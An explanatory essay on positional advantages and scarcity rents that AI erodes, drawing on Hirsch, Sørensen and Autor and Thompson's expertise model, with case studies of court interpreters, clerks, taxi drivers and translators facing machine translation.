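# Which Positional Advantages AI Erodes First, and the Political Backlash That Follows

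## What a positional advantage is

A positional advantage is a benefit a person gets from having something that others lack, so it shrinks as that thing becomes common. A second language brings in work where few people speak it. A fluent letter stands out in a pile of clumsy ones. University degrees and professional licences can be valuable for the same reason. Artificial intelligence (AI) now supplies some of these things at very low cost, chiefly through language models, which are programs that write, translate and answer questions in ordinary prose. People who held the advantage then lose income or standing, and some go to legislatures, courts and unions to defend what they have left.

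The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional good" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) to help explain why economic growth kept disappointing people who already had enough food, clothing and shelter. He divided the economy in two. In the material economy, productivity can keep rising, so most people eventually get the goods. The positional economy covers whatever is "scarce in some absolute or socially imposed sense" or spoils when too many people use it, such as Old Master paintings, unspoilt landscapes, quiet suburbs and top jobs. Growth gives more people the money to bid for these things without creating more of them. Hirsch concluded in the chapter *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity* that no amount of growth could satisfy the desire for distinction, exclusive access or leadership.

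### Rank and scarcity

Hirsch never wrote a one-line definition, and later writers have used the term in different ways. The strict sense comes from the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift. In *More on Positional Goods*, a 2004 post on the blog Crooked Timber, Brighouse (posting as Harry) wrote that a good is positional if its absolute value to its owner depends on the owner's place in the distribution of that good. A master's degree, for example, loses value in the job market when rivals have doctorates, even though its holder knows as much as before. Brighouse and Swift add that many goods also have value that doesn't depend on rank. Education, for instance, also teaches people things.

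The looser sense is based on scarcity. *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025) reconstructs Hirsch's original concept as scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, at least in the short or medium term, unless quality falls. These goods can cause trouble even when nobody cares about status. For example, people want access to the seashore because they like the sea, but the amount of shore is limited.

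Tyssedal argues that rank matters because of scarcity. In one example, ten people compete for three attractive jobs, and employers pick the three with the most education. Education is strictly positional here, but only because the jobs are few. If all ten get more schooling, there are still only three jobs. Hirsch described this in the 1970s as a longer obstacle course, in which candidates spend more years and money to reach posts that their parents reached with less.

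The looser sense is more useful for studying AI, because the supply of most of the advantages at stake was never strictly fixed. Anyone can learn Spanish, for example, but it takes years. Time and effort limited the supply, and AI removes part of that limit. Hirsch's son Donald noticed an early version of this about 25 years after the book, in an essay that appears in the University of Ferrara's *Note Biografiche*. He wrote that any knowledge people can reduce to data now travels the world at no marginal cost. His example was the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which put its course materials online for free. Places at MIT stayed scarce, and the university stressed that reading the materials was not the same as an MIT education.

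### Scarcity rent

Economists call the financial side of a positional advantage a scarcity rent, meaning the part of a wage or fee that exists only because few people can do the work or are allowed to. In *Foundations of a Neo-Ricardian Class Analysis* (2004), the sociologist Aage Sørensen defined a rent as the difference between what an asset earns and what it would earn under open competition, where the price just covers the cost of making the asset available. If a practitioner charges $100 for an hour that would cost $70 in an open market, the rent is $30.

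On Sørensen's account, someone whose higher salary only makes up for six years of training collects no rent. The pay gap between graduates and everyone else therefore includes a return on the graduates' own investment as well as any rent. Rents come from monopolies (including those that governments create through licences), from skills that fit only one job, and from rare talent that training alone cannot produce.

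Some rents are short-lived because outsiders who see an unusually high return are free to enter, and they add supply until the excess disappears. Sørensen, following the economist Alfred Marshall, calls these short-lived rents quasi-rents. Other rents last because a law, a trade association or prohibitive costs keep newcomers out.

In *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (2025), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo use a narrower definition, in which a worker's rent is the amount by which their wage exceeds what they could earn elsewhere. Licensing rules and bargaining can create such rents, but the definition excludes high pay for specialised skill. The paper's results therefore apply more to advantages that come from permission to do a job than to those that come from the ability to do it.

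### One interpreter, three sources

Positional advantages at work come from scarce skills, trusted signals and legal exclusion. A Spanish–English interpreter with a degree who works in the United States federal courts has all three.

A court interpreter's skill is expertise, meaning knowledge that the task requires and most workers lack. It takes more than speaking two languages. The oral part of the federal certification examination tests simultaneous interpretation (talking while the witness talks), consecutive interpretation (waiting for a pause) and translating a written document aloud on sight.

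A signal, such as the degree, is something that takes effort or money to obtain and that others treat as evidence of ability. The U.S. Courts' *Interpreter Categories* page lists no degree among the requirements for court work, so the degree is useful elsewhere, with law firms or agencies whose staff speak no Spanish and must rely on such evidence. The court certificate also serves as a signal in that private market, in addition to its legal role.

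The U.S. Code gives certified interpreters a strong preference in federal court. The presiding judge must use the most available certified interpreter, and may use another competent one only when no certified interpreter is reasonably available. Congress included this rule in the original Court Interpreters Act of 1978. The courts also limit entry to certification. They now offer the examination only in Spanish, and they capped registration for the August 2026 oral test at 400 candidates.

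The fee schedule on the U.S. Courts' *Federal Court Interpreters* page roughly puts a price on this kind of advantage. A certified interpreter earns $566 for a full day, a "professionally qualified" one (who has, for example, passed the United Nations test) $495, and a "language skilled" one without certification $350. Staff posts pay well; slides from the interpreters' association NMTIA (2026) list one in Dallas with a starting salary of $135,382.

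Only part of the $216 gap between the top and bottom fees is rent on the certificate, meaning pay for having permission rather than for being better at the job. The fee schedule doesn't show how large that part is. Certified interpreters have proved more skill, many of the others work in languages that have no federal examination, and court administrators set the fees, so no market has tested them.

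### What AI does to each source

AI erodes the advantage of a scarce skill by adding suppliers. A court that once had to hire a translator for every document can now produce a draft itself. The Superior Court in Orange County, California, did this for Spanish and Vietnamese, the two languages it needed most. According to the State Justice Institute, which supports state courts, the court adapted a commercial product to legal vocabulary and hired certified translators and interpreters to check the output, which improved accuracy, cut costs and sped up cases. The court still uses translators, but they now check drafts instead of writing them. Checking may pay better or worse than writing, depending on which tasks remain and how many people can do them.

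*Navigating AI in court translation*, from the National Center for State Courts, a research and support body for state courts, calls regular review by certified translators and interpreters essential. If courts follow that advice, certification keeps some of its value even where software produces most of the translation.

A signal loses its value differently, by becoming uninformative. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026), an opinion piece by Lauri Lovén, a computing researcher at the University of Oulu, describes how this happens. Institutions have long relied on a correlation between work that looks competent and people who are competent. AI reduces the effort of producing plausible work faster than the effort of checking it, which breaks the correlation. An agency that used to judge translators by a polished sample now learns little from it, because a weak translator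 can send one just as good. The strong translator is as able as before but has lost an easy way to prove it. Lovén presents this as an argument, without measurements.

Legal exclusion is harder for AI to erode, because better translation software does not repeal a statute. But AI can replace people in work that the rule does not cover. In comments to a committee of California's Judicial Council, Language Access Advocates (2026) reported that at least 32 county courts had relied on machine translation at various points between about 2020 and 2026 for services outside the courtroom, such as those at counters and clerks' windows. Human interpreters can therefore keep the hearings while gradually losing the work around them.

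Licensing comes under strain even in the work it protects. Lovén points out that a licence holds up the price of a service while AI cuts the cost of producing it, and calls the resulting rents politically unstable. A buyer who pays $500 without much complaint for work that visibly takes a day may question the licensing rule when the same fee covers twenty minutes of checking.

### What an exposure score measures

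Much of the argument about who will lose starts from AI exposure scores, which estimate how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or speed up. Researchers typically break the job into tasks, judge each one against what AI can do, and add up the share that qualifies.

Earlier waves of automation mostly affected routine work, and education offered some protection. *From human capital to asset ownership*, by the sociologist Gerbrand Tholen (2026), reviews newer studies and finds broadly the reverse for AI, with high-skill white-collar jobs the most exposed and manual jobs the least. One of the studies ranks legal services and securities among the most exposed industries. Another estimates that 11% of tasks in the United Kingdom are within reach of generative AI now and that up to 60% could be over time, so the estimate depends heavily on what the researcher assumes about the future.

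None of these figures is a forecast of job loss. As Tholen argues, knowing that AI *can* do a professional task tells us little about whether an employer will use it to replace the worker, help the worker, simplify the job or demand more of it. A score also doesn't show who keeps the money saved.

An exposure score also misses two of the three sources of advantage, legal protection and signals. A freelance translator of sales brochures and a certified court interpreter might get similar scores for their written work, though a statute protects only the interpreter. A warehouse supervisor whose daily tasks AI can barely do has a low score, but may still lose the edge that a well-written application used to give. Exposure is a reasonable first guess about where a scarce skill will get cheaper, but it is close to irrelevant for the other two sources.

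### Who gains when an advantage erodes

A group's loss is not the same thing as a loss to society, because somebody is usually on the other side of it. Buyers pay less. Outsiders get into work that the old barrier kept from them, such as the able applicant who writes poor English. Then there are people who never had the service at any price. Language Access Advocates describe a Spanish-speaking woman in San Luis Obispo County who could get no information about her eviction case, by phone or in person, because the court lacked Spanish-speaking staff and interpreters and its recordings and signs were in English only. For her the alternative to machine translation was not a $566 interpreter. It was nothing. (The advocates include the courts' use of machine translation in the same list as this failure, and a wrong translation of an eviction notice can do harm of its own.)

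How much others gain depends on the kind of value that erodes. A tenant who becomes able to read her lease is better off no matter how many of her neighbours can do the same. But if all ten candidates for three jobs have polished application letters, the employer still hires only three and has to find another way to choose them. Different people may get the jobs, which matters a great deal to them.

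A real saving for buyers can benefit society less than it seems. Acemoglu and Restrepo explain why, and a made-up example shows the logic. A worker earns $40 an hour in a protected job and could earn $30 elsewhere. A machine does the same work for $35. The firm buys the machine and saves $5, the worker moves and loses $10, and the economy has used $35 of resources to replace labour worth $30. The wage overstated the cost of the labour because a quarter of it was rent. Had the machine cost $10, the firm would have saved $30, the worker would still have lost $10, and society would have gained $20.

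Using US data from 1980 to 2016, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation pushed workers out of jobs that paid about 35% more than their alternatives. The cost savings raised productivity by 3% over the whole period, but the inefficient targeting of well-paid jobs cancelled 60–90% of that gain. This is a serious caveat to the view that breaking up privileges is beneficial. However, the estimate concerns industrial robots and office software. Machine translation costs so much less than an interpreter that the waste should be smaller wherever the translation is good enough. Opening a protected job to more people would avoid this waste entirely, because it requires no spending on machines.

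The owners of the technology may also keep a large share of the savings that would otherwise go to the tenant or the law firm. Tholen argues that competition among AI tools weakens the bargaining position of educated workers, while a few firms control the underlying cloud platforms, hardware and proprietary models and can charge for access. This argument is theoretical, and how far it holds depends on how hard AI suppliers compete on price.

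The people who lose a positional advantage know who they are, whoever ends up with the gain. Sørensen argued that rents create opposing interests, because holders want to protect them and the people who pay them want them gone. But a rent that vanishes in a year gives its holders little time to organise, while one protected by law gives them time and a law to defend. The order in which AI erodes these advantages therefore matters to the politics. Which go first, and what do the people who lose them do about it?

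## How automation raises or lowers the price of expertise

Automation can raise the price of the skills it affects as well as lower it. Between 1980 and 2018, computers took over much of the routine work of American accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks became fewer and better paid, while inventory clerks became far more numerous and earned less. The two jobs would have had similar exposure scores, because software could do a large share of both.

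In *Expertise* (2025), MIT researchers David Autor and Neil Thompson argue that automation affected accounting and inventory clerks differently because it took over the easy part of one job and the hard part of the other. Accounting software did the filing and basic arithmetic and left clerks with reconciliation and problem-solving, which take training. For inventory clerks, software and handheld scanners took over tracking and pricing, which had been the hard part, and left them counting and stocking.

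### Pay and the hardest remaining task

In their model, a job is a bundle of tasks that one person has to do together. Most professionals file their own travel claims, for instance, because only the traveller knows what each receipt was for. Tasks differ in the expertise they require, and anyone who can do a hard task can also do the easier ones. Someone who can't do the hardest task can't hold the job, however good they are at the rest. The hardest task therefore determines how many people can compete for the job, which strongly affects the pay.

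In the formal version, each task has a difficulty *t* between 0 and 1, and a worker with expertise *e* can do it only if *e* is at least *t*. Occupation φ requires every task up to difficulty φ, plus some generic tasks that anybody can do but no machine can. Machines can do all tasks up to difficulty *I*. A worker therefore qualifies for occupation φ if *e* is at least φ, or if *I* is at least φ, because machines can then do every task that requires expertise.

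Earlier models of automation dealt mainly with demand for labour. If machines do more of a job's tasks, firms need less labour for it, so pay and employment tend to fall together. Autor and Thompson add an effect on the supply of workers. Automating a job's hardest task lets more people qualify for it, so employment rises and pay falls. But automating an easy task leaves the entry requirement unchanged and makes the people who meet it more productive.

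### A worked example

Suppose one unit of a product takes an hour to make, half of it on a simple task and half on an expert task. Buyers want *Q* = 500 − 8*p* units an hour at price *p*, general work elsewhere pays $20 an hour, and machines cost nothing to run. One hundred people can do the expert task. They make 100 units an hour, which sell for $50 each, so each expert earns $50 an hour, $30 more than general work pays. Part of the $30 may repay their training, and the rest is scarcity rent.

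| | Before | Expert task automated | Simple task automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 100 | 210 | 80 |
| Units per hour | 100 | 420 | 160 |
| Price per unit | $50 | $10 | $42.50 |
| Hourly wage | $50 | $20 | $85 |

If a machine takes the expert task, anyone can do what is left, and competition pulls the wage down to $20. Each unit now needs half an hour of labour, so it costs $10 and sells for $10. Buyers take 420 units, which keeps 210 people busy. Employment has more than doubled, and the experts have lost 60% of their pay. Buyers gain much more than the experts lose. Compared with what they would have been willing to pay, buyers are $10,400 an hour better off, while the 100 experts together lose $3,000. (A licence that still kept newcomers out would preserve much of the experts' pay, even though the work had become easy.)

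If the machine does the simple task instead, only expert work remains in the job. Suppose only 80 of the 100 experts can do it. Each makes two units an hour, the 160 units sell for $42.50 each, and the wage is $85 an hour. The other 20 move to general work at $20 an hour. If all 100 had stayed, they would have made 200 units an hour, sold them for $37.50 each and earned $75 an hour. So $25 of the $35 rise in pay comes from higher productivity and $10 from the smaller pool of experts.

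The rise in experts' earnings depends on how buyers respond to a lower price. If demand were *Q* = 200 − 2*p*, the starting point would still be 100 units at $50, but 160 units would sell for only $20 each, and the 80 remaining experts would earn $40 each, down from $50. Autor and Thompson rule this case out by assuming that demand for every occupation's output is elastic, so a price cut raises total spending on it. The example also assumes that the number of experts falls from 100 to 80. In the formal model, the number of people in an expert job stays constant in absolute terms and falls only relative to the number in jobs that have become easy.

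The order in which tasks are automated also matters. In Autor and Thompson's model, automation moves from easier tasks to harder ones. Pay in an expert job rises with each step because workers become more productive, then drops at once to the general level when automation reaches the job's hardest task. A profession whose pay has risen through ten years of automation may therefore be close to losing its advantage.

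Automation can lower the expertise a job requires and later raise it. *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), an essay by Autor and Thompson, uses Amazon's warehouses as an example. Inventory systems first took most of the thinking out of the work, which opened it to large numbers of people. Robots are now taking over the physical part, which could leave fewer but more technical and better-paid jobs.

### Measuring expertise from job descriptions

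To test the model, Autor and Thompson based their measure of expertise on vocabulary, so that it would not simply repeat pay or education. Specialists coin words for things they often discuss and other people rarely mention, so a task description that needs such words probably describes specialised work. Autor and Thompson scored words by how rare they are in American reading matter, from school texts to college ones, and by how closely they belong to one subject. "Elasticity" counts as an expert word because it is rare and nearly always appears in economics. "Pernicious" is also rare, but it is weaker evidence of expertise because it appears in everything from journalism to medicine. A task's score is the average over its words, and an occupation's score is the average over its tasks.

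The descriptions come from two US government databases, the 1977 *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* and the 2018 edition of its successor, O*NET. The databases word the same task differently, so the researchers matched tasks using software that measures how similar sentences are in meaning, and set the cut-off after checking 600 proposed matches by hand. They counted a 1977 task with no close match in 2018 as removed, and a 2018 task with no close match in 1977 as added. For file clerks, for example, operating keypunch machines was removed and entering data into computers was added. The researchers then joined the scores to data on wages and employment in 303 occupations in 1980 and 2018.

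The scores contain some oddities. Dental assistants rank above computer scientists, and executives score too low because their task descriptions are vague ("prepare plans"). Overall, though, the scores track pay. Occupations one standard deviation higher in expertise paid about 16% more in 1980 and 31% more in 2018. The gaps shrink to about 7% and 12% once the comparison allows for workers' education and the broad type of occupation. (*Beyond Job Displacement* gives the larger pair as if it already allowed for both.)

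### What happened to wages and employment

In the main test, when an occupation's tasks became one standard deviation more expert over time, its wages rose by about 18% relative to other occupations. The increase was similar whether the occupation had lost easy tasks or gained hard ones. A rise in expertise of a tenth of a standard deviation went with a fall in employment of about 5%. With expertise held constant, a 10% increase in the number of tasks went with wages about 3% higher and employment about 14% higher.

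These effects are statistically clear, but changes in expertise alone account for only about 4% of the variation in wage growth and 2% of the variation in employment growth. A change of one standard deviation is also very large. Between 1980 and 2018, expertise requirements rose most in clerical work, but only by about an eighth of a standard deviation for that broad group, though some single occupations changed much more.

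Autor and Thompson then looked for evidence of causation. Two-thirds of the tasks that disappeared were routine, meaning they followed explicit rules a programmer could write down. For each occupation, the researchers calculated how the expertise it required would change if it lost every routine task it had in 1977. Wages fell in the occupations that stood to lose expertise and rose in those that stood to gain it.

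The employment half of this test is weaker. The effect on employment is close to zero across all 300 occupations, and appears only when the researchers leave out four that collapsed (telephone operators and three groups of machine operators). They exclude these because the model assumes every job keeps some tasks that no machine can do, and these jobs barely did. But a pessimist about AI would dispute that assumption. The model describes partial automation, so its predictions don't apply to workers whose whole job a machine can do.

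A rise in an occupation's average wage may also overstate what its original members gained. In the worked example, the wage rises from $50 to $85, but the original 100 experts average only $72 when the 20 who left are counted. Autor and Thompson could not separate pay rises for the people who stayed from changes in who did the job.

### Clerks, taxi drivers and proofreaders

The number of accounting clerks fell by about a third between 1980 and 2018, from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, after inflation, rose 39%, from $13.07 to $18.17. Over the same years, the number of inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell 13%, from $14.30 to $12.43. Pay across the whole economy rose by roughly a quarter, so accounting clerks' pay rose about a tenth relative to the average worker's, while inventory clerks' pay fell about 30%. Autor and Thompson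 acknowledge another possible explanation for the falling number of accounting clerks, which is that firms may have needed fewer of them once each could do more.

The taxi driver is Thompson's favourite illustration. In MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, he explains that drivers once stood out by knowing the local streets, until satellite navigation automated that knowledge and brought "lower wages, but many more drivers." The employment half is right. According to Autor's 2026 lecture slides on *Expertise*, the number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs stood 40% above its 1980 level in 2000 and 249% above it in 2018, so it grew about two and a half times in eighteen years. (The slide's own title puts the increase at 209%, which is one percentage subtracted from the other.)

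Drivers' pay fell only relative to pay in other occupations. After inflation, it rose from 12% to 16% above its 1980 level, while pay in other occupations rose from 13% to 20% above. Navigation software explains only part of the influx of drivers, because ride-hailing apps also arrived in those years and let people drive for hire without a taxi licence.

Proofreaders moved in the opposite direction. Their numbers fell by about half between 2000 and 2018, while their pay rose from 22% to 44% above its 1980 level. One task they no longer had to do was lay the proof and the original side by side on a reading board, which takes little skill. People who sell fluent prose may not benefit from language models in the same way, because spelling software left the judgement to the proofreader, and a language model can attempt that too.

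### When AI helps novices most

Early experiments suggested that AI assistants would mostly do what navigation did for taxi drivers. Novices gained most, because the assistant supplied the part of the job they could not yet do. Guy Lichtinger's *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* collects the best-known results. Among more than 5,000 customer-support agents, the less experienced resolved 30% more issues an hour with an AI assistant. The most experienced became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work slipped a little. At Boston Consulting Group, the quality of consultants' work improved by about 43% for those who started in the bottom half and 17% for those in the top half. In a 2023 writing experiment on college-educated professionals, ChatGPT also helped most those who had scored lowest without it.

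Programmers showed a similar pattern. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes three field experiments at large firms in which a coding assistant raised the number of tasks developers completed, with the less experienced gaining most. But programming experiments may overstate the gains at work. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) reports that gains shrink substantially outside the laboratory, where developers have to deal with old code, colleagues and quality checks.

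The support agents also seem to have learned from their assistant. When it went down, those who had used it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. The company had trained the system on conversations by its best agents, so in effect it passed their technique to everyone else. This helped novices and customers, but it also made the veterans' skill less scarce.

The experiments measured output on a set task, not pay. Autor and Thompson's model suggests that the same result can lower an experienced worker's wage, since novices who can match veterans can compete with them for work. Freelance markets give a better view of prices because buyers can switch suppliers from one job to the next.

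The same pattern appears in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), in which Guillermo Cruces and colleagues gave 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 a business problem like one they might face at work. Without AI, the better-educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher. With AI, the gap was 0.139, about a quarter as large. The better educated still got somewhat more out of the assistant, and education still made a difference in a follow-up exercise that everyone did without it. Employers would therefore see a larger gap if they tested staff without AI than if they let them use it.

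### Whether better AI favours the most able

Many people expect the early pattern to reverse as AI improves. A strong assistant can take on larger and vaguer projects, and the people who profit most will be those who know what to ask for and can tell when the answer is wrong.

Some evidence supports this. When the Boston consultants worked on a problem beyond GPT-4's abilities, those using the model were 19% less likely to reach a correct solution than those working without it. In Kenya, AI advice to small-business owners widened the gap between the stronger and weaker businesses. According to *Verified, not generated* (2026), AI narrows gaps when it supplies expertise that weaker users lack or when it does the task reliably, but it widens gaps or makes people do worse when they must decide for themselves which parts of the output to accept.

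In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Bharat Anand and Lihi Idan (2026) had participants teach themselves a technical subject, some with a language model and others with traditional materials. Scores rose on average with the model, but unevenly. Skill at drawing out, filtering and checking the model's answers predicted who gained, while grades and prior knowledge did not. Participants who were poor at this gained little or even did worse. Results became less uneven when the researchers supplied maps of the concepts involved. AI may therefore favour a different group from those who held the old advantage, and an employer can shrink the new group's lead by standardising how staff use the tool.

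Lichtinger objects that the experiments behind the levelling story give everyone the same task, whereas juniors and seniors at work do different ones. A first-year law associate drafts memos, which AI does well, while a partner manages clients. Autor and Thompson make the same argument about programmers. Writing working code is a supporting part of a senior engineer's job but the main skill a junior offers, so the same tool can raise the senior's pay and lower the junior's. Lichtinger also reports that firms that adopt AI have cut junior employment relative to other firms. In medicine, AI may instead hurt senior workers. If it can diagnose, doctors lose some of what sets them apart, and nurse practitioners can do more where the law allows it.

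Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) argues that today's gains from AI come mainly from experts who built their judgement before AI existed. If firms stop training juniors, there will be fewer such experts later, which in Autor and Thompson's framework would raise the pay of those who remain. Autor and Thompson expect training to move to arrangements like apprenticeships and medical residencies, where novices already gain experience before entering the open market.

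On balance, the objection is right about work that still needs a person to catch the errors, but it weakens as AI improves. Models in 2026 are far stronger than GPT-4 and can easily do many tasks that AI once couldn't, so weaker users no longer have to spot mistakes on those tasks. In chess, teams of a person and a computer briefly beat either one alone, until computers improved so much that the person added nothing. The most able people may gain the most from AI for some years and still eventually lose their advantage.

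### Adding up the effects

Two groups of economists have tried to estimate how AI will affect pay across the whole economy, and they disagree. Lukas Althoff and Hugo Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, expect AI to reduce inequality. In their model, AI can make people faster at a task, take it over, or simplify it so that less skilled people can do it. In their middle scenario, the ratio of 90th-percentile to 10th-percentile pay falls by 24%, and average wages rise by 28%. Nearly all of the reduction in inequality comes from simplification. Occupations that gain the most jobs are often those whose relative pay falls most, as with the inventory clerks. Verbal skills lose the most value, while manual and mathematical skills keep much of theirs.

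Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger (2026) reach the opposite conclusion on inequality in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*. They used language models to rate 19,265 tasks in 923 occupations for how much time AI could save and how much it could lower the expertise required. Easier entry compresses pay in their model too, but inequality rises overall because workers in the top occupations stay scarce and become more productive. The time savings are largest in the most expert occupations, and at the very top few outsiders are close enough to qualify even after AI lowers the expertise required. Occupations in the upper middle also become substantially more productive, but they lose much of their scarcity.

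The disagreement is over whether AI's productivity gains favour expert occupations. Althoff and Reichardt find that these gains barely change relative wages, while Hosseini and Lichtinger find that they outweigh the levelling effect of easier entry. Both groups use language models to judge what AI can do to each task, and neither measures what has actually happened. When Althoff and Reichardt include the cost of adopting AI, which is highest for less skilled workers, their estimated rise in average wages drops from 28% to 0.3%, although the pay ratio still falls by 15%.

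The two groups do agree that easier entry lowers the premium on scarce expertise, and there is some early evidence from AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite a study of job postings in 39 countries after the release of ChatGPT, in which advertised wages rose where automation raised the expertise a job required but not where it lowered it. They expect the effect to be gradual because workers need time to retrain. In their model, about 80% of the long-run effect arrives within nine years.

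New kinds of work may restore some of the value that expertise loses to automation. Between 2011 and 2023, 18% of American workers held types of jobs introduced since 1970, according to the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, and such work pays more because the expertise it needs is still scarce. However, the new jobs usually go to different people from those who lost the old ones. Autor and Thompson point out that factory workers displaced by machines rarely became programmers.

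## Language skills and translators

Translators have competed with machines for longer than most white-collar workers, so their pay and numbers show effects of automation that studies of other occupations can often only forecast. The work was easy to automate early partly because a translation is a digital file, which software can deliver as easily as a person can, and because many buyers need only a usable version. According to *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (Colliander, 2026), John Zimmerman, whose Swiss non-profit has translated more than 10,000 Wikipedia articles with AI, thinks unedited machine output is often the right choice for internal documents and product lists. Most translation also needs no licence, though some papers for courts and government agencies require the sign-off of an expert human translator, according to an article quoted by Chemjobber (2023).

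Machine translation had decades to improve before chatbots arrived. Carl Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at Oxford, traces its history from an IBM experiment in 1954, through a slump after a sceptical report in 1966, to Babel Fish, a free online service launched in 1997. Google Translate followed in 2006 and became a phone app in 2010. Google moved it to neural networks in 2016 and 2017, and it now handles about a trillion words a month.

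Translators supplied much of the raw material for this progress. Many work with a translation memory, a database that stores each sentence next to its translation. Agencies use it to pay less for sentences that resemble earlier ones, and contracts usually give the agency or the client the right to reuse the database. Yamada (2026) explains in *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* that these sentence pairs are also ideal training data. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, came out of research on machine translation. Yamada doesn't claim that translators' work alone produced chatbots, which learn mostly from text in one language at a time.

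### Google Translate and translators' jobs

Llanos-Paredes and Frey asked whether translators did worse in the parts of the United States where people adopted Google Translate most. They compared 695 local labour markets in the years after the app came out in 2010, using local search interest in Google Translate to measure its use.

Llanos-Paredes and Frey found that translator employment did worse where people used Google Translate more. Simply comparing places could mislead, because a city with a growing immigrant population, for example, may use Google Translate more and also need more interpreters, which would hide any damage from the software. They therefore used an instrumental variable, an outside influence that changes Google Translate use and affects translators' jobs only through that use. If employment still falls where that influence raises use, local conditions are a much less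 likely explanation. They also ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where none should exist. The result held in both checks.

Frey estimates that machine translation prevented about 28,000 translator jobs from being created between 2010 and 2023. Coconote's *AI Impact on Translation Jobs* (2025), a set of lecture notes on the study, reports that each 1% increase in machine translation use reduced employment growth by 0.7 percentage points. With a 1% increase in use, an area where translator jobs would have grown by 3% would have seen 2.3% growth instead.

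The figure of 28,000 refers to jobs that would otherwise have existed, and doesn't mean that 28,000 people lost theirs. Suppose a city has 100 translators, and ten years later it has 115 instead of the 130 it would otherwise have had. This can happen without anyone being dismissed. The 15 people who would have become translators lost out, but they did something else and most of them will never know it. Those already in the job may notice only fewer offers and smaller raises.

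The study also covers people who use a second language in some other job, such as a nurse who speaks Spanish or a sales representative who speaks German. In areas that used machine translation heavily, demand grew more slowly for all five languages studied, which were Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French and German. The slowdown was milder in IT and engineering, which Frey attributes to the need for subtle conversations in technical work. A bilingual nurse loses less than a translator because the nurse's job survives and only the extra value of the language shrinks, but this loss could affect far more people. The study can't measure how much that value has fallen, because job advertisements show how often employers ask for a language and not how much less they now pay for it.

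The translation-software firm wxrks objects that ordinary people search for Google Translate, while the large companies that buy most translation go through vendors and long-term contracts. This is a fair criticism of using search interest as a measure, but if searches are only a noisy guide to how much firms use the software, the noise would tend to make the estimated effect too small. The firm also says that agencies draw on networks of freelancers and rarely advertise jobs. That matters for the findings on language skills, which come from job advertisements, but much less for the employment result, which uses data on people in work.

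### From slower growth to falling numbers

For a long time there were good reasons for optimism about translators' jobs. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) reported that US government forecasters still expected demand for translators to grow rapidly. In Lightcast's *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* (2023), an economist at the labour-data firm said translators were using AI to get more done and weren't losing their jobs to it. As late as June 2024, Michigan Public (2024) reported that the "great AI massacre of translator jobs" had not arrived. These accounts were compatible with the Oxford study, because job growth can slow without layoffs.

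The Financial Times' 2026 newsletter *How AI has de-skilled translation* reports that the number of interpreters and translators in the US rose steeply until around 2010, then barely grew, and has fallen markedly in the last five years. Their share of all US employment is now almost 20% below its peak, though their number has fallen by less because total employment has grown. Their pay peaked relative to the average for the whole economy around 2010, and it is now consistently below that average for the first time.

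Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025), a short summary of the Oxford study, instead reports that translators' wages dipped after Google Translate appeared and recovered as translators moved to harder work. Both accounts can be true because, as with taxi drivers, pay can rise and still fall behind everyone else's.

The US figures cover employees only, and freelancers seem to have fared worse. *AI-Driven Labor Substitution* found that Google's switch to neural networks had already cut the number of human translation jobs on one online marketplace. *AI and Jobs* (2023) then measured the first effect of ChatGPT. In a matched sample of 2,276 people, it compared translation freelancers with similar freelancers in construction design, whose work the chatbot could hardly do. Translators took on about 9% fewer jobs than the comparison implied they would have without ChatGPT.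 The Financial Times reported that new translation projects on major online marketplaces had fallen by almost 50% two years after ChatGPT's release. *AI and jobs*, a 2025 research review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, estimates that demand for skills such as writing and translation on these platforms fell by 20–50%.

Surveys point the same way but are weaker evidence. The best-known comes from the Society of Authors, a British writers' organisation, which approached 12,500 members and other authors in January 2024, according to Serena Barone in *Society of Authors*. Among the translators who answered, 36% had lost work to generative AI and 43% had seen their income from translating fall, Literary Hub reports. But only about 6% of the people approached replied, and those whom AI had hurt had more reason to. The Bookseller reports 787 respondents, including novelists, poets, journalists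 and illustrators, so the percentages for translators come from a much smaller group. The survey is also nearly three years old, and AI is now much better. Colliander's more recent report from Sweden has similar figures. In a survey by the union DIK, 36% of translators found it harder to get assignments because of AI, 46% said it was pushing pay down, and a third had changed careers or were considering it.

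### Checking the machine's draft

Much of the translation work that remains is now post-editing, in which a translator corrects a machine's draft. The Financial Times interviewed Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles into Czech. One big agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it moved to post-editing. Čermoch would have to get through more than three times as much video per hour to earn the same. In another translator's field, agencies cut rates per word by about half.

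Agencies justify the lower rates by saying that correcting a draft is faster. A quick skim is faster, but a thorough check requires reading the original and the draft side by side. Mark Rawson, who translates between Chinese and English, called it "two or three times harder than pure translation work". Translators therefore have to choose between earning much less per hour and working so fast that they miss errors.

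Buyers often can't tell when a translation is wrong. Clumsy wording used to be a sign of mistakes, but AI now writes fluently even when it is wrong. Colliander describes a medical text in which the Greek letter μ, for micro, became "milli", which would multiply a dose by a thousand. In a legal text, the French phrase for "Mrs X, married to Y" became a statement that X was marrying Y. Zimmerman's organisation studied 119 Wikipedia articles and found that its translators changed 27% of the AI's text before publication. Three-quarters of the corrections dealt with errors the AI had introduced, and 5–6% of the errors changed the meaning. Zimmerman concluded that the texts could not be published unchecked. The work took 1,068 hours, or about nine hours per article, so even cheap translation can still take a lot of human time.

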